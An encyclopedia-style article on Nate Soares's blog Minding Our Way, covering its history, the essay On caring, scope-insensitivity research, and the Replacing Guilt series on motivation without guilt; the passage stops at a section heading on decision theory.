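# Minding Our Way: the history and ideas of Nate Soares's blog

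## What is Minding Our Way, and how did it begin, run and slow down?

Minding Our Way is the personal blog of Nate Soares, an American researcher who works on the risks of artificial intelligence. Soares started it in 2014, within months of leaving a job as a software engineer at Google, and seems to have written most of it by spring 2016. Its main subject is how to care about problems far larger than oneself and keep working on them without using guilt as motivation. Soares is better known today as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and as co-author, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

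Soares introduced the blog in a post called *Minding our way to the heavens*. He planned to use it for at least two things, writing about his attempts to become more the kind of person he wanted to be and discussing the careful creation of superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any human. The name is a pun, in which "minding" presumably stands for the first aim and the heavens for the second. He expected to mix rationality techniques, mathematics and armchair philosophy, and hoped for something like *Slate Star Codex*, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, with less medicine and more math. Soares said he was "dead serious" about saving the universe, but the rest of the post is jokey.

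Soares wanted readers with no background to be able to follow him, and he asked them to complain in the comments whenever he was unclear. So the introduction is also a short guide to his social circles.

Soares's employer, MIRI, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, told the US Senate that MIRI studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI systems safe. Soares said that such intelligences seem possible to create but rather difficult to aim, and that his job was to work out how to aim them before somebody released a badly aimed one.

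LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and, increasingly, on AI. According to Soares, its main idea is that the brain does not do the right thing by default, and that a person can do much better with hard work and vigilance. Members trade techniques for this and have developed a lot of shared jargon, which Soares warned he would borrow.

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and then try to do it. Some give money to global health charities. Others work on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future. Soares counted his own AI research as this second kind of effective altruism.

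### From Google to MIRI

Soares graduated from George Washington University in 2011 with a degree in computer science and economics. While working for Google in Seattle, he began studying the courses MIRI recommended, and he got through much of the material before attending a MIRI workshop in December 2013. He briefly planned to stay at Google, do research for MIRI on the side and donate part of his salary, because he was not confident that his research would be worth more than his donations. MIRI then offered him a job. MIRI (2014) announced the hire on 13 March and listed writing among the ways he had shown at the workshop that he could contribute.

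In *Introductions*, Soares (2015) counted a dozen papers from his first year at MIRI, half of them with himself as primary author, along with six conferences and a study guide for students who wanted to enter the field. Six of the papers belonged to MIRI's technical agenda, a set of research problems it presented in January 2015 at a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. He was also posting on the blog every week for at least part of that first year.

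Soares was soon promoted to executive director. On 6 May 2015, Muehlhauser told supporters that he was leaving to do research at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and that Soares would replace him with the board's unanimous support (Muehlhauser, 2015, *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*). Soares took over on 1 June (Muehlhauser, 2015, *June 2015 Newsletter*).

Soares was MIRI's executive director for eight years. In 2023 public communication replaced technical research as the institute's first priority, and MIRI reorganised its leadership at about the same time. Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, became CEO, on trial from February and officially from June (MIRI, 2023, *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*). Soares became president, a post he still holds, and stayed on the board.

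### The first posts

The introductory post is undated, but it most likely comes from summer 2014 or the first weeks of September. Soares writes in it as a MIRI researcher, which rules out anything before the spring of that year, and he recommends Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in the middle of the year. In September, Soares (2014) told LessWrong readers that the text of *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* came from "my new blog". The first follow-up to that post appeared on 20 September.

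Soares said in the introduction that he had already "seeded" the blog with his posts from LessWrong, where he had been writing since at least early 2014. He linked to one of those posts, *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, when he wrote about productivity again on the blog that autumn.

The September posts were about decision theory, the formal study of how to choose between actions, and three of them appeared on LessWrong that month. They were close to what he had promised, including the mathematics. Within a few weeks the blog had changed character. The blog's index lists a run of eight posts ending in December with *This is a Dawn* (Soares, 2014), which is about the Bay Area Secular Solstice, a nonreligious winter gathering. Six of the eight give advice on productivity, motivation or sleep. The other is a short story, which he wrote in the spirit of National Novel Writing Month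 and introduced as "this week's post". In another of the eight, he told readers what to expect "next week". So by November he was posting weekly, and superintelligence had largely disappeared from the titles.

### How the posts reached other sites

Soares reposted some posts to LessWrong himself, at about the time he wrote them. The clearest case is his posts on decision theory. He said he had recently been explaining MIRI's research to outsiders, and several had told him they had seen plenty of decision theory on LessWrong without ever understanding what it had to do with AI. He warned LessWrong readers that he wrote his blog for a wider audience, so the tone might seem off and the content a bit basic, and he said he hoped they would correct his mistakes. Commenters tried to, and they argued at length over whether the standard theory could be rescued simply by ruling out impossible outcomes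 before choosing.

Many more posts reached LessWrong as mirrors, copies added in some cases years after the original. They deal with motivation, productivity, sound reasoning and personal development. Readers can easily assume that a mirror appeared on LessWrong at the time, because it shows an old date. For example, the LessWrong copy of *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015; So8res is Soares's username) is dated 19 April 2015, is labelled as a link to the blog and has no comments.

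The posts seem most likely to have been copied in early 2022. The best dated evidence is *Replacing Guilt* (So8res, 2022), which gathers the blog's longest series into an ordered collection on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical research on AI. The collection is dated 2 March 2022, though some of the copies in it could be older. If the estimate is right, the dates on the mirrors are those of the original posts, entered afterwards. The April 2015 post fits this, since Soares promises in it to publish the next instalment "tomorrow".

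*Replacing Guilt* has spread further than the rest of the blog. The Effective Altruism Forum hosts a copy, credited to Minding Our Way, and Gianluca Truda produced an audio version with Soares's permission.

### The long series and the slowdown

The blog's busiest stretch can be dated fairly closely from its mirrors. The series opened on 19 April 2015 and has 38 posts in five parts, plus a separate conclusion. In October 2025 the Alignment Forum listed all 39 as ten years old. It listed *Moving towards the goal*, a post from late 2014, as eleven years old shortly before it turned eleven. The site must therefore round to the nearest year, which puts the whole series, including the conclusion, between roughly April 2015 and April 2016.

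The evidence for the blog as a whole is rougher. Its index lists eight posts per page, and the position of the solstice post in November 2026 implied about 64 newer posts, assuming every page is full. Subtracting the 39 leaves about 25.

| Period | Posts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 3, all on decision theory | LessWrong cross-posts |
| Late autumn 2014 to the December solstice | 8, about one a week | The blog's index and remarks in the posts |
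| 19 April 2015 to spring 2016 at the latest | 39, the series and its conclusion | Dates and ages on the mirrors |
| All other times from the solstice to November 2026 | About 25 | Estimate from the index |

The last row covers nearly eleven years, and it probably makes the later ones look more active than they were. About four months separate the solstice post from the start of the series. If Soares kept posting weekly through that winter, about sixteen or seventeen of the 25 posts date from those months, which leaves fewer than ten for everything after the series ended. That estimate could be off by several posts in either direction, but Soares clearly wrote steadily for about a year and a half and very little after that.

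### Did running MIRI end the blog?

The dates conflict with the simplest form of the common explanation for the slowdown, which is that Soares no longer had time for the blog after he became executive director.

He opened the series 17 days before MIRI announced his promotion and six weeks before he took over on 1 June. Even at two posts a week, he would have published only a dozen or so of the 38 by then. Most of the series, the longest and most ambitious work on the blog, must therefore date from his first year in charge. He was not winding the blog down in his first days in the job, either. On 10 June 2015, in *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, he offered to talk about personal growth and "mindhacking", which he said he touched on frequently in his blog. When someone asked what he would now do differently, he replied that he would think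 much more about global coordination and engaging with academics, and much less about specific math problems.

Being executive director doesn't seem to rule out a personal blog either. Muehlhauser said in his farewell that he would "continue to write" about the future of AI on his blog, which suggests that he had written it while he was director.

The job may still have slowed the blog gradually, so that Soares finished the series he had promised and then had no time to start another. When the research team had three people, he told supporters that growing it was one of his top priorities, and that work increases as a team grows. But MIRI said in 2023 that Bourgon had long handled much of the day-to-day running while Soares concentrated on strategy and research. Soares called the handover largely "an enshrinement of the status quo".

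If the executive job had kept Soares from writing, one might expect him to post more after handing it over. He cannot have posted much more, because the index has room for only about 25 posts outside the series in the whole period since 2014, and three years of weekly posts would come to more than 150. This is only weak evidence against the job as the cause, because he remained a central figure at MIRI and spent part of those years on a book. It is just as possible that he had said most of what he wanted to say about guilt and motivation by 2016. Soares has given no known reason for slowing down.

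## Why does the blog say that feelings are a poor guide to large problems?

In October 2014, within weeks of the decision theory posts, Soares published *On caring*, which argues for acting on large problems without waiting to feel how large they are. It begins with his observation that if someone told him the star Sirius was as big as a million Earths, he would feel that this was a lot of Earths, and he would feel almost exactly the same about a billion. He makes a token effort to tell the two numbers apart when he hears them together, but either one alone just feels big.

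This matters to him because there can be very many of the things he cares about. Billions of people live in poverty, and Soares holds that a death is just as tragic if it happens far away or he never hears of it. So he says he cares about every person on the planet, even though he has no feeling large enough to match.

Soares calls the inner sense of how much one cares the "care-o-meter". He says his own can cope with about 150 people but doesn't go up to billions. Saving one life would probably feel about as good as saving the world, so the feeling is no use for choosing between them. He recommends finding something you care about, putting a number on it, multiplying, and trusting the result more than the feeling. In his sense, a caring person does the right thing even when the feeling doesn't come, much as a brave person does the right thing while afraid.

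Soares also thinks that people like Gandhi and Nelson Mandela had ordinary care-o-meters and had learned not to trust them. He gives no evidence for this, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. His argument relies on a psychological claim, that feelings fail to keep up with numbers, and an ethical one, that a distant stranger matters as much as anyone else. Many of his critics accept the psychological claim but reject the ethical one.

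### The evidence on scope insensitivity

Scope insensitivity is the tendency of feelings about a problem not to grow in proportion to its size. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they would pay. In the classic experiment, described in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups told that 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds were at stake offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

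The effect also appears when human lives are at risk. The LessWrong essay *Scope Insensitivity* describes a study of chlorinated drinking water in which the stated risk of death rose about 600-fold, but the amount people would pay rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

One commenter on that essay suspected that budgets explain much of this. Someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't pay $1,000,000 to save 100,000, and may settle for a fair share of the cost instead. That probably keeps answers from rising in proportion when the numbers are very large. But it explains the bird experiment poorly, because many people who can afford $80 can afford $160, and a fair share of saving 200,000 birds should still be larger than a fair share of saving 2,000.

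Other experiments suggest that emotion is a cause. *Frozen by stress* (2019) describes one by Hsee and Rottenstreich, who asked people to donate to save pandas. When the presentation was emotionally rich, people offered about as much for one panda as for four. They gave more weight to the number when the presentation was plainer. This is good evidence for Soares's advice, since it suggests that people handle quantity better when their feelings are less involved.

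The figure of 150 has much less support. Soares gives no source for it, and feelings seem to fail far earlier. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) measured feelings through self-reports and bodily responses and found that compassion may begin to decline with the second endangered life. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) found that the brain's response can also shrink as more lives are at risk. If so, the care-o-meter is worse than Soares thought, because its reading can fall when it should rise.

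### Daniel and the oiled birds

Soares works through the multiplication with a story, which begins with three people who give to charity mainly for social reasons. Alice gives $20 to a fundraiser who has cornered her in the street, Bob gives $100 after a friend challenges him on Facebook, and Christine gives a few hundred dollars to help her sorority beat a rival. All three would find it rude if someone asked why they didn't give everything they had.

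Daniel is a college student who meets a fundraiser shortly after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. He has been thinking about scope insensitivity, so he imagines a single oiled bird flopping towards him on a beach instead of just asking himself how he feels about thousands of them. He decides he would spend three minutes washing it, or pay $3 for someone else to do it. Then he multiplies by the number of birds and concludes, with growing horror, that helping them is worth at least two months of hard work or $50,000 to him.

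These figures are only roughly consistent. At $3 a bird, $50,000 would save about 16,700 birds, and washing that many at three minutes each would take some 830 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work. To finish in two months, Daniel would have to wash birds for almost 14 hours a day without a day off. Two months of ordinary working weeks would cover about 7,000 birds, or about $21,000 at $3 each. Soares says only that the spill oiled "thousands and thousands" of birds, and he offers both figures as minimums, so the mismatch doesn't weaken the argument.

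The $3 is a bigger worry, because any error in it gets multiplied too. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) reviews research which found that donors tend to be more willing to help a victim who has a face, a name or a story. Daniel's bird, which arrives at his feet with its eyes barely open, is vivid in a similar way. He considers whether the vivid picture has swayed him and decides that it hasn't, but he relies on introspection, which Soares has just said to distrust.

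Daniel then repeats the exercise for factory farming, hunger, war, neglected children and the future of humanity, and finds that acting on how much he cares would take far more time and money than he has. So he reverses his decision about the birds. He still thinks a bird is worth $3, but he can't spend the $3 on it because the same money would do more good elsewhere. In the end he gives nothing to the birds, just as he would have done if he had walked past the fundraiser, but his reason is different. He now sees the birds as his problem rather than somebody else's, and gives them nothing because too many bigger problems come first.

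Multiplying isn't enough for Daniel to work out where his money should go instead. He would also need to know how much each dollar would reduce each problem, and Soares says little about this in the essay. Soares admits that he doesn't "really know yet" what people should do, and suggests a few places to start, including MIRI. He adds that he isn't trying to make anyone feel guilty, because he thinks guilt is a poor long-term motive.

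### The price of a life and its value

If Daniel can put a price of $3 on a bird, he can presumably put one on a person, which many people find repugnant. In *The value of a life*, Soares (2015) argued that anyone who wants to save as many lives as possible has to use such a price, but that it doesn't measure what a life is worth.

He makes the point with a fable about a village of people who never die of old age. A dragon arrives and demands a yearly tax of gold from each of them, in proportion to age, and eats those who can't pay. The villagers mine until they collapse, and lose ten people in the first year and fifty in the second. In the third year they stop to make tools and look after themselves, and lose a hundred. In the fourth they lose two. Over time they build an economy around saving lives. It includes films, which raise morale and so help people dig up more gold. By then, saving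 one more life costs about as much as a thousand cinema tickets.

A villager called Alice concludes that a life is worth a thousand trips to the cinema. Bob replies that a life is almost beyond price. Soares thinks Alice is right about how the villagers must spend their gold, but he agrees with Bob about what a life is worth. Without the dragon, they would give up far more than a thousand films to save a friend. The price is low because small sums decide who the dragon eats.

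Soares thinks our own situation is similar. He estimates that saving a life costs a few thousand dollars in poor countries and a few million in rich ones. He imagines a button with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a random person, and says that anyone offered $10 to press it should do so and give the money to a charity that saves lives. A million presses would kill one person on average and raise $10 million, enough to save 2,000 people at $5,000 each. Soares estimates that driving a car for a year carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing somebody, which is as dangerous as pressing the button a hundred times.

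He insists that it is terrible for this to be the best strategy. In a richer future, he writes, humanity might tear apart a thousand suns to prevent one untimely death, and a life is worth as much today as it would be then. He measures how bad things are by the gap between that value and a few thousand dollars.

Soares cross-posted *The value of a life* to the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter agreed with nearly everything except the part about the suns. Those resources could support trillions of beings in great comfort for billions of years, so the commenter thought it unlikely that anyone should ever use them to prevent one death, except in unusual cases such as a symbolic rescue. That seems right, but the distinction requires only a world in which people could afford to pay much more for a life than they do now, and rich countries already do. Another commenter noted that the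 US Department of Transportation recommended a figure of $9.1 million per life.

A more serious problem with the button is that many people believe killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and that saving lives elsewhere doesn't make up for a killing. Soares mentions people who resist the sum on ethical grounds, but dismisses their reasons as "convoluted" without examining them. His comparison with driving is a better answer, because almost everyone already accepts putting strangers at a small risk for convenience.

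### Is the care-o-meter really broken?

The most direct objection came from a LessWrong commenter who thought nothing was wrong with the care-o-meter. On this view, people who feel little about a huge number of birds really do care little, and merely wish they cared more. Calling the care-o-meter broken is like blaming the thermometer for a fever. The objection is mostly about ethics rather than psychology, because the commenter can accept every experiment above and still deny that people have some truer level of concern that their feelings don't reflect.

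The best reply is that the readings contradict each other. Someone who would pay $3 for one bird and $88 for 200,000 values a bird at $3 in the first case and less than a twentieth of a cent in the second. At least one of those figures must be a bad guide to what that person values, but it needn't be the smaller one. Another commenter pointed out that Daniel could just as well divide as multiply. If he isn't willing to pay for thousands of birds, perhaps he shouldn't pay for one.

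Soares's case for multiplying is stronger for people than for birds. He told one critic that he tends to care a good deal about people once he knows them well, and that he doesn't think they matter less just because he hasn't met them yet. People also have long experience of caring about individuals and none of caring about a billion at once, so their judgement about one person is probably more reliable. This won't persuade someone who thinks friendship itself creates the duty to care, and psychology can't settle that disagreement.

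### Does value add up?

Another commenter wouldn't spend $3 on a single bird, and thought it would be hypocritical to do so and then eat chicken for dinner, but cared about mass deaths of birds and would pay to prevent the loss of a species. This ethical objection succeeds for birds. If the species is what matters, the value of one bird is close to zero, and multiplying it gives the wrong answer. In reply to a similar complaint, Soares said that readers could choose a different thought experiment and that his own figure for a bird wasn't $3. He needs only some case in which individuals matter, and few people would say that a famine matters only because it threatens the human species.

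A reader who admired the essay wrote a longer reply in 2025, saying that many of its intuitions "don't ring true". Other things being equal, this reader is indifferent between a world of 800 million people and one of 80 billion, and sees a child's death from a preventable disease as far more tragic than the peaceful death of an 80-year-old. This too is a disagreement about ethics, and it seriously weakens one part of Soares's case. He counts quadrillions of possible future people among the stakes, but they matter little to someone who doesn't think a larger population is better. His argument about people alive today still holds, because one can be indifferent to how many people come into existence and still think it twice as good to save two children from malaria as to save one.

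### Should feelings catch up instead?

One LessWrong writer contrasted Soares's way of caring with that of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this writer's account, Soares overrides his gut feelings and calculates, while Carlsmith tries to bring his feelings into line with what he knows about the world's suffering, including any he causes himself. The writer thought Carlsmith's way was safer, because if a person follows a calculation based on a mistaken picture of the world, they can go badly wrong with nothing to hold them back.

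The objection concerns psychology and method, since both approaches aim to take large problems seriously. It is also somewhat unfair to Soares, as its writer conceded when another commenter doubted that Soares would want to override feelings at all. Soares said in 2014 that "emotions are the compass". He wanted people to consult them about small things, where they work, and to use arithmetic for the rest.

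The experiments partly support both sides. Västfjäll and colleagues reversed the fading of compassion by describing several lives as more of a single unit, so feelings can change with how people picture a problem. But nobody has shown that feelings can grow a billionfold, and there seems to be no substitute for multiplying when comparing problems of very different sizes. Feelings are more useful as a check on the result. If a calculation leads to a recommendation that seems monstrous, that is a good reason to recheck the assumptions.

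Some readers instead felt too much. One commenter followed Daniel in treating every problem in the world as his own, found it "literally unbearable", and gave up the premise to escape the conclusion. That reaction is a practical problem for an essay meant to get people to act, though it doesn't show that the premise is false.

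## What does the Replacing Guilt series propose in place of guilt?

Anyone who takes on the world's problems as Daniel did can easily start to feel guilty about every hour they spend on something else. Soares considers guilt an unhealthy and inefficient motive that is especially common among effective altruists. In *Replacing Guilt*, he tries to replace it entirely with intrinsic motivation, which comes from wanting the result itself.

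In the opening post, Soares describes two ways that guilt motivates people. Some watch television all evening, feel terrible, and use that feeling to force themselves to work the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they are exhausted, so they keep wearing themselves out. He wants people to binge less and feel less bad afterwards, and to feel worthwhile even if they stop before they are exhausted.

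### Listless guilt and the Stamp Collector

The first part, *Fighting for something*, is about listless guilt, the vague sense that one should be doing something else, for example after twelve hours of video games. Soares calls it "restless guilt" in the closing post. He mostly finds it in people who believe that nothing matters or that everyone is selfish, but who still want something more from life. So he starts by arguing that people can care about things outside their own heads.

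Soares makes his argument through a story about a robot that always chooses whatever will get it the most stamps. Some philosophers discover that its program can't observe its stamps directly and relies on a model of the world built from sensor readings. They conclude that it can't really be after stamps and must be trying to raise a stamp count in its own memory. Soares replies that the program has no more direct access to its memory than to its stamps. It predicts what each action would lead to, then takes the one it expects to produce the most stamps.

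The two theories can be tested by offering to raise the robot's count without adding any stamps. A robot that cared only about the count would accept. The robot in the story refuses, and the philosophers invent a hidden quantity called "stampyness" to explain why. They later explain human behavior the same way. When a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, they decide that the pleasure of choosing to jump must have outweighed everything else.

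The story shows that a mind can care about the world while knowing it only through a model, but not that human minds do. Soares accepts that someone could build a machine that cared only about its internal count. His evidence about people comes from a second thought experiment, in which a psychologist offers you a dollar for permission to shoot your old dog and promises to alter your memory and perceptions so that you never notice the dog is gone. Soares says most people refuse, although accepting would leave them with the same experiences and an extra dollar. A sceptic can reply that they refuse because the idea is unpleasant at the time, but any choice could be explained that way.

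A LessWrong commenter raised a more practical problem. If the robot stopped caring about stamps one day, it might ask why it had ever wanted them, and "it just wants stamps" would be no help. Many people with listless guilt seem to be in that position. Soares suggests that they imagine being omnipotent, ask what they would change, and look for an answer that moves them, not one that only sounds good. The answer could be as small as rescuing one person from a bad situation.

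This often makes the guilt more painful, because the person now feels guilty about neglecting something in particular. Soares counts that as progress, since he has tools for specific guilt but not for the vague kind. He advises readers who already have strong specific guilts to consider skipping the exercise.

### Dropping "should"

In the second part, *Drop your obligations*, Soares argues that the word "should" hides the reasons for doing things. Someone who wakes up ill and thinks "I should go to the pharmacy" has to either make the trip or feel like a bad person. If they think "I'd feel better at work if I went to the pharmacy", they can weigh the trip against a day of feeling ill, and either choice is acceptable. He recommends carrying a tally counter to notice each "should", then learning to restate the sentence as a consequence. "I should call my father" might become "he'll be lonely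 if I don't call".

In *Not because you "should"*, Soares advises people never to do anything just because they should. When a friend told him that she couldn't make herself clean her room, he suggested that she stop trying to force herself. Either she would find that she didn't mind the mess, or part of her would start to worry and she would find a time to clean because she wanted to. He applies the same reasoning to someone who wants an ice cream but feels they should give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. If the thought of never giving again makes them uneasy, they want to help as well as have the ice cream, and can look for a way to do both.

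The friend might also want a clean room and still never clean it. Soares admits that people often decide on one thing and do another, and he leaves this to the third part. He also concedes that some people will do less good once they drop their shoulds. He expects that far more charity is lost when people treat their own wish to help as an outside demand and come to resent it, but he gives no figures for either group.

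### A television binge, worked through

The third part, *Half monkey, half god*, deals with people who fail to do what they have honestly decided to do. Soares describes humans as monkeys who have taken on enormous tasks and compare themselves with imaginary creatures that have complete control over their minds. He offers three tools for moving guilt to where he thinks people can deal with it. They might apply, for example, to a student who means to study but watches television until three in the morning and feels awful the next day.

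Soares calls the first tool refinement. The student asks exactly what they would have done instead, down to the book and chapter. Sometimes people can't think of anything better, perhaps because they badly needed rest, and the guilt disappears. This student decides they should have read chapter four and gone to bed at midnight.

The student is still left with a "should", so they turn to internalization and imagine never opening the textbook again. If the thought brings relief, they can drop the obligation. If it alarms them, they keep asking why until they reach something they want, such as becoming a nurse. "Because I'd be a bad person" doesn't count, since it only replaces one obligation with another.

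The last tool is realism. The student asks whether a human in their position could have done what they now wish they had. Reading a difficult chapter after a twelve-hour day may have been impossible. But if they have stayed up late three times that week, they have a habit they would like to change, and Soares wants any remaining guilt to be about the habit rather than last night.

He then argues that guilt doesn't work against a habit either, and compares it to a threat. Someone who threatens to break the legs of anyone who steals their food hopes never to have to do it, and if they break legs every day, the threat isn't working. Guilt works when it keeps people from punching strangers, because they almost never do it and so almost never feel guilty. The student feels guilty every week and still watches television, and may also feel too bad to work, which gives them more to feel guilty about.

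Soares draws too strong a conclusion from this. A deterrent can reduce something without stopping it, as speeding fines presumably do. A student who binges once a week with guilt might binge four times a week without it, so recurring guilt doesn't show that guilt has no effect. To find out, the student would have to see how often they binge without it.

Soares's alternative, which is to treat the habit as a scientific experiment, could help with that. The student writes down what happened before each binge, guesses at a cause, changes something, and treats another binge as evidence that the guess was wrong. In *Where coulds go*, Soares suggests looking for the real choice earlier than the obvious one. He doesn't expect himself to stop halfway through a gripping book, so he treats starting one as a single action that takes five to twenty hours. The student could likewise treat the first episode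 as a decision to stay up until three, and save it for Fridays. If fixing the habit would take more effort than it is worth, they can accept the occasional lost evening.

He keeps one feeling that people might call guilt. He once came home two hours late for a date, without phoning, and found his girlfriend worried on the bed. The realisation felt like a punch in the gut. He thinks people should learn all they can from that moment, but he has never found a use for the days of regret that can follow.

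### What is left without guilt?

Before starting the fourth part, Soares reported that three people had told him he had broken their motivation systems. One cared less about their work, another could no longer force themselves to work, and the third could no longer use guilt to motivate themselves. He replied that he had partly intended this, because guilt can do harm in the long run, but he wanted to replace their old motives, not just remove them.

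That is a reasonable answer to the person who could no longer use guilt, but it is less reassuring for the one who stopped caring about the work, because Soares wants people to rely on that care. Publishing the series in instalments probably made this problem worse, since early readers spent months weakening their old motives before he described new ones. Anyone who depends on guilt to keep a job would do well to finish the series before giving up the guilt.

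*The dark world* proposes resolve in place of guilt, and Soares thinks people can draw it from looking directly at what is wrong. When they pass a beggar, they may look away, make an excuse, blame a political party or feel guilty, and he thinks these are all ways to avoid a worse pain. He advises them to notice the impulse, stay with the pain, and treat it as a reason to change things. He counts even the thought that their money would do more good elsewhere as avoidance, though it may be true. Daniel gives nothing to the birds for that reason.

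Akash, a LessWrong reader who summarised the whole series, describes a technique from this part for facing bad news. People often explain a painful fact in a way that makes it bearable, and Soares suggests asking "what if" about the explanation they are avoiding. For example, someone might ask, "What if my partner doesn't love me, and it's because I communicate badly? What would I do then?"

This seems like poor advice for the reader who found *On caring* unbearable and needed less exposure to the world's suffering. Soares does try to limit the gloom. In Akash's summary, Soares tells people to be as grim as the task in front of them requires, however bad the world is, and to relax when they rest. He also argues that despair is a reminder that something is worth saving. About 150,000 people die every day, but people also fall in love and make discoveries.

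### Confidence all the way up

The last part, *Fire within*, describes attitudes that Soares thinks leave little room for guilt. The main one is "confidence all the way up", his way of acting under uncertainty. People kept telling him he seemed very confident, which surprised him because he was usually the first in a conversation to give probabilities and error bars.

Soares explains that he makes up for a lack of confidence at one level with confidence at the next. If he isn't sure of a claim, he may still trust his analysis. If he doubts the analysis, he can rely on his methods of reasoning, and if those are flawed too, he counts on his friends and other safeguards to make him notice. If his thinking is so bad that nothing can correct it, he expects to fail, and he has come to terms with that.

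Soares gives the example of someone who asks how a society could break up monopolies. A person paralysed by uncertainty offers no answers, while an overconfident person makes up bad ones and believes them. He recommends coming up with several bad answers, working out what is wrong with each, and using what you learn.

Soares says eight of the ten most competent people he has met seem to think this way. This is weak evidence, because he judged both their competence and their mindset, and confident people may look more competent. He also doesn't say how many incompetent people have the same attitude. His advice is most convincing when mistakes are easy to correct. He says that the right response to uncertainty "is not to proceed at half speed", but half speed can be sensible when a mistake would be permanent and waiting would bring more information.

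Soares follows this with three "dubious virtues": desperation, recklessness and defiance. In the audio version, the introduction to desperation includes his warning that showing it towards people can strain relationships, while desperation towards a goal is vital. Such desperation is hard to combine with his earlier advice to work at a sustainable pace, and a reader who already works to exhaustion may remember only the call for desperation.

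### The evidence on self-compassion

Soares supports his claims about guilt with his own experience and that of people he has met. He thinks frantic work done to avoid guilt is no more productive than work people want to do, even before counting the days lost to feeling terrible. A proper test would randomly assign guilt-driven people to follow his advice or carry on as before, then measure how much they got done over several months.

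One of Soares's two preliminary posts warns against "failing with abandon", a pattern psychologists call the "abstinence violation effect". The South Eastern Health and Social Care Trust (2023), a public health body in Northern Ireland, explains the effect in a booklet on self-compassion. For example, a dieter eats a few biscuits, decides that they will never manage the diet, and keeps eating. If self-criticism can turn a small lapse into a large one, the student who feels awful about one late night may be more likely to have another. But the booklet is advice for the public and gives no measure of how often this happens.

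An experiment with 167 parents of children under 12 comes closer to testing Soares's approach. According to mindbodygreen, a wellness website, the researchers first measured how self-compassionate the parents generally were. They then asked the parents to write about something they had done as parents that made them feel guilty or ashamed, such as screaming at a child in public, and split them into two groups. The website took the results as support for practising self-compassion. This fits Soares's claim that people can recover from mistakes without punishing themselves, but it offers little evidence on whether they will also get more done, as he claims.

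Soares's own exercise, in *Self compassion*, is similar. He tells readers to check on the monkey, meaning themselves, and promise to support it even when it fails. *Guilt that doesn't track performance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the guilt to work that never gives a signal to stop. It recommends fixed hours, projects with clear ends, and physical release through movement or crying. For people who work to exhaustion, a fixed finishing time is probably easier to try than a new source of motivation.

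### Do people sometimes deserve to feel guilty?

The strongest case for guilt is *The missing mood about EA guilt*, by the blogger acotra, which responds to anti-guilt advice in general and doesn't name Soares. The blogger works well over forty hours a week out of a sense of moral obligation, and thinks they would have chosen an easier career if they felt less of it. They accept that some effective altruists would achieve more if they felt less guilty, but doubt that the people who give this advice have checked whether it applies to the person they're advising.

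The deeper objection is moral. According to acotra, people who do wrong don't need to explore their true values but "need to start doing the right thing." If a Catholic priest felt guilty about his lust for a stranger, it would be ridiculous to tell him to drop the word "should" and listen both to the part of him that wants sex and to the part that doesn't. A friend could help him keep his vow or tell him that Catholicism is false. Similarly, anyone who wants to talk effective altruists out of their guilt has to argue that they don't have the obligation they feel guilty about failing to meet.

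Soares says that no stone tablet in the stars lays down what is right, and that it is "perfectly fine" not to care about anything larger than oneself. He thinks a real moral commitment feels like an honour. His example is Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children to safety during the Holocaust, escaped after the Nazis tortured her, and went back to rescuing children. acotra instead admires the guilt of Oskar Schindler, another rescuer, and doesn't believe Schindler would have done more if he had felt less guilty. Soares admits that he has no idea what Sendler felt, and neither example shows which motive works better for most people.

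The objection is most convincing when the failures harm other people. By Soares's rule, a kleptomaniac who keeps stealing should stop relying on guilt and start experimenting. acotra calls a similar hope, that therapy could replace guilty vigilance, "quite the gamble to take on other people's stuff". The student's television binge mostly harms the student, so experimenting is much easier to defend in that case.

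Neglecting distant strangers is harder to classify. In *On caring*, Soares argued that their deaths are as tragic as any others, and a reader who accepts that may well conclude that ignoring these strangers is a serious wrong. Soares can consistently hold that the deaths are terrible and that nobody has a duty to prevent them, but he needs an ethical argument for that position, which advice about motivation can't provide.

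### Readers and later editions

Akash thought nearly everyone they knew should spend five minutes checking whether the series might help them, and that at least a fifth should read all of it. In *An unofficial Replacing Guilt tier list*, Akash put the post about Sendler in the top tier. One commenter on the summary said such advice had always seemed obvious to them, but they had never managed to act on any of it.

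The series has also reached people outside the forums that host it. Literal, a website for readers, lists the series as a book, and two users gave it five stars in 2022 and 2023. LessWrong has a separate version, *Replacing Guilt [Atlas Fellowship]*, named after a programme for talented high-school students. Gianluca Truda's audio version led another listener to publish a summary on LessWrong that called the series excellent. That listener didn't report chronic guilt, and Akash doesn't struggle much with guilt, so their praise is poor evidence that the series helps the people Soares wrote it for.

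## How much does the blog say about decision theory and AI risk?

All three of the blog's posts on decision theory open with the same note, in which Soares warns that thoughts from his job had "leaked into the blog" and that readers may want to skip them. He probably added the note later, because it is missing from the LessWrong copy of *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, where he instead announces a series of "four or five posts".

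Soares had set out to write one short post arguing that the standard theory of rational choice fails on a very common kind of problem, and that a powerful AI built to use that theory would soon rewrite itself to stop using it. The three posts he published argue only for the first claim. At the end of the third, he promised to turn to artificial agents next, but he doesn't seem to have published that post. The three make up fewer than one in twenty of the blog's posts.

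### How causal decision theory works

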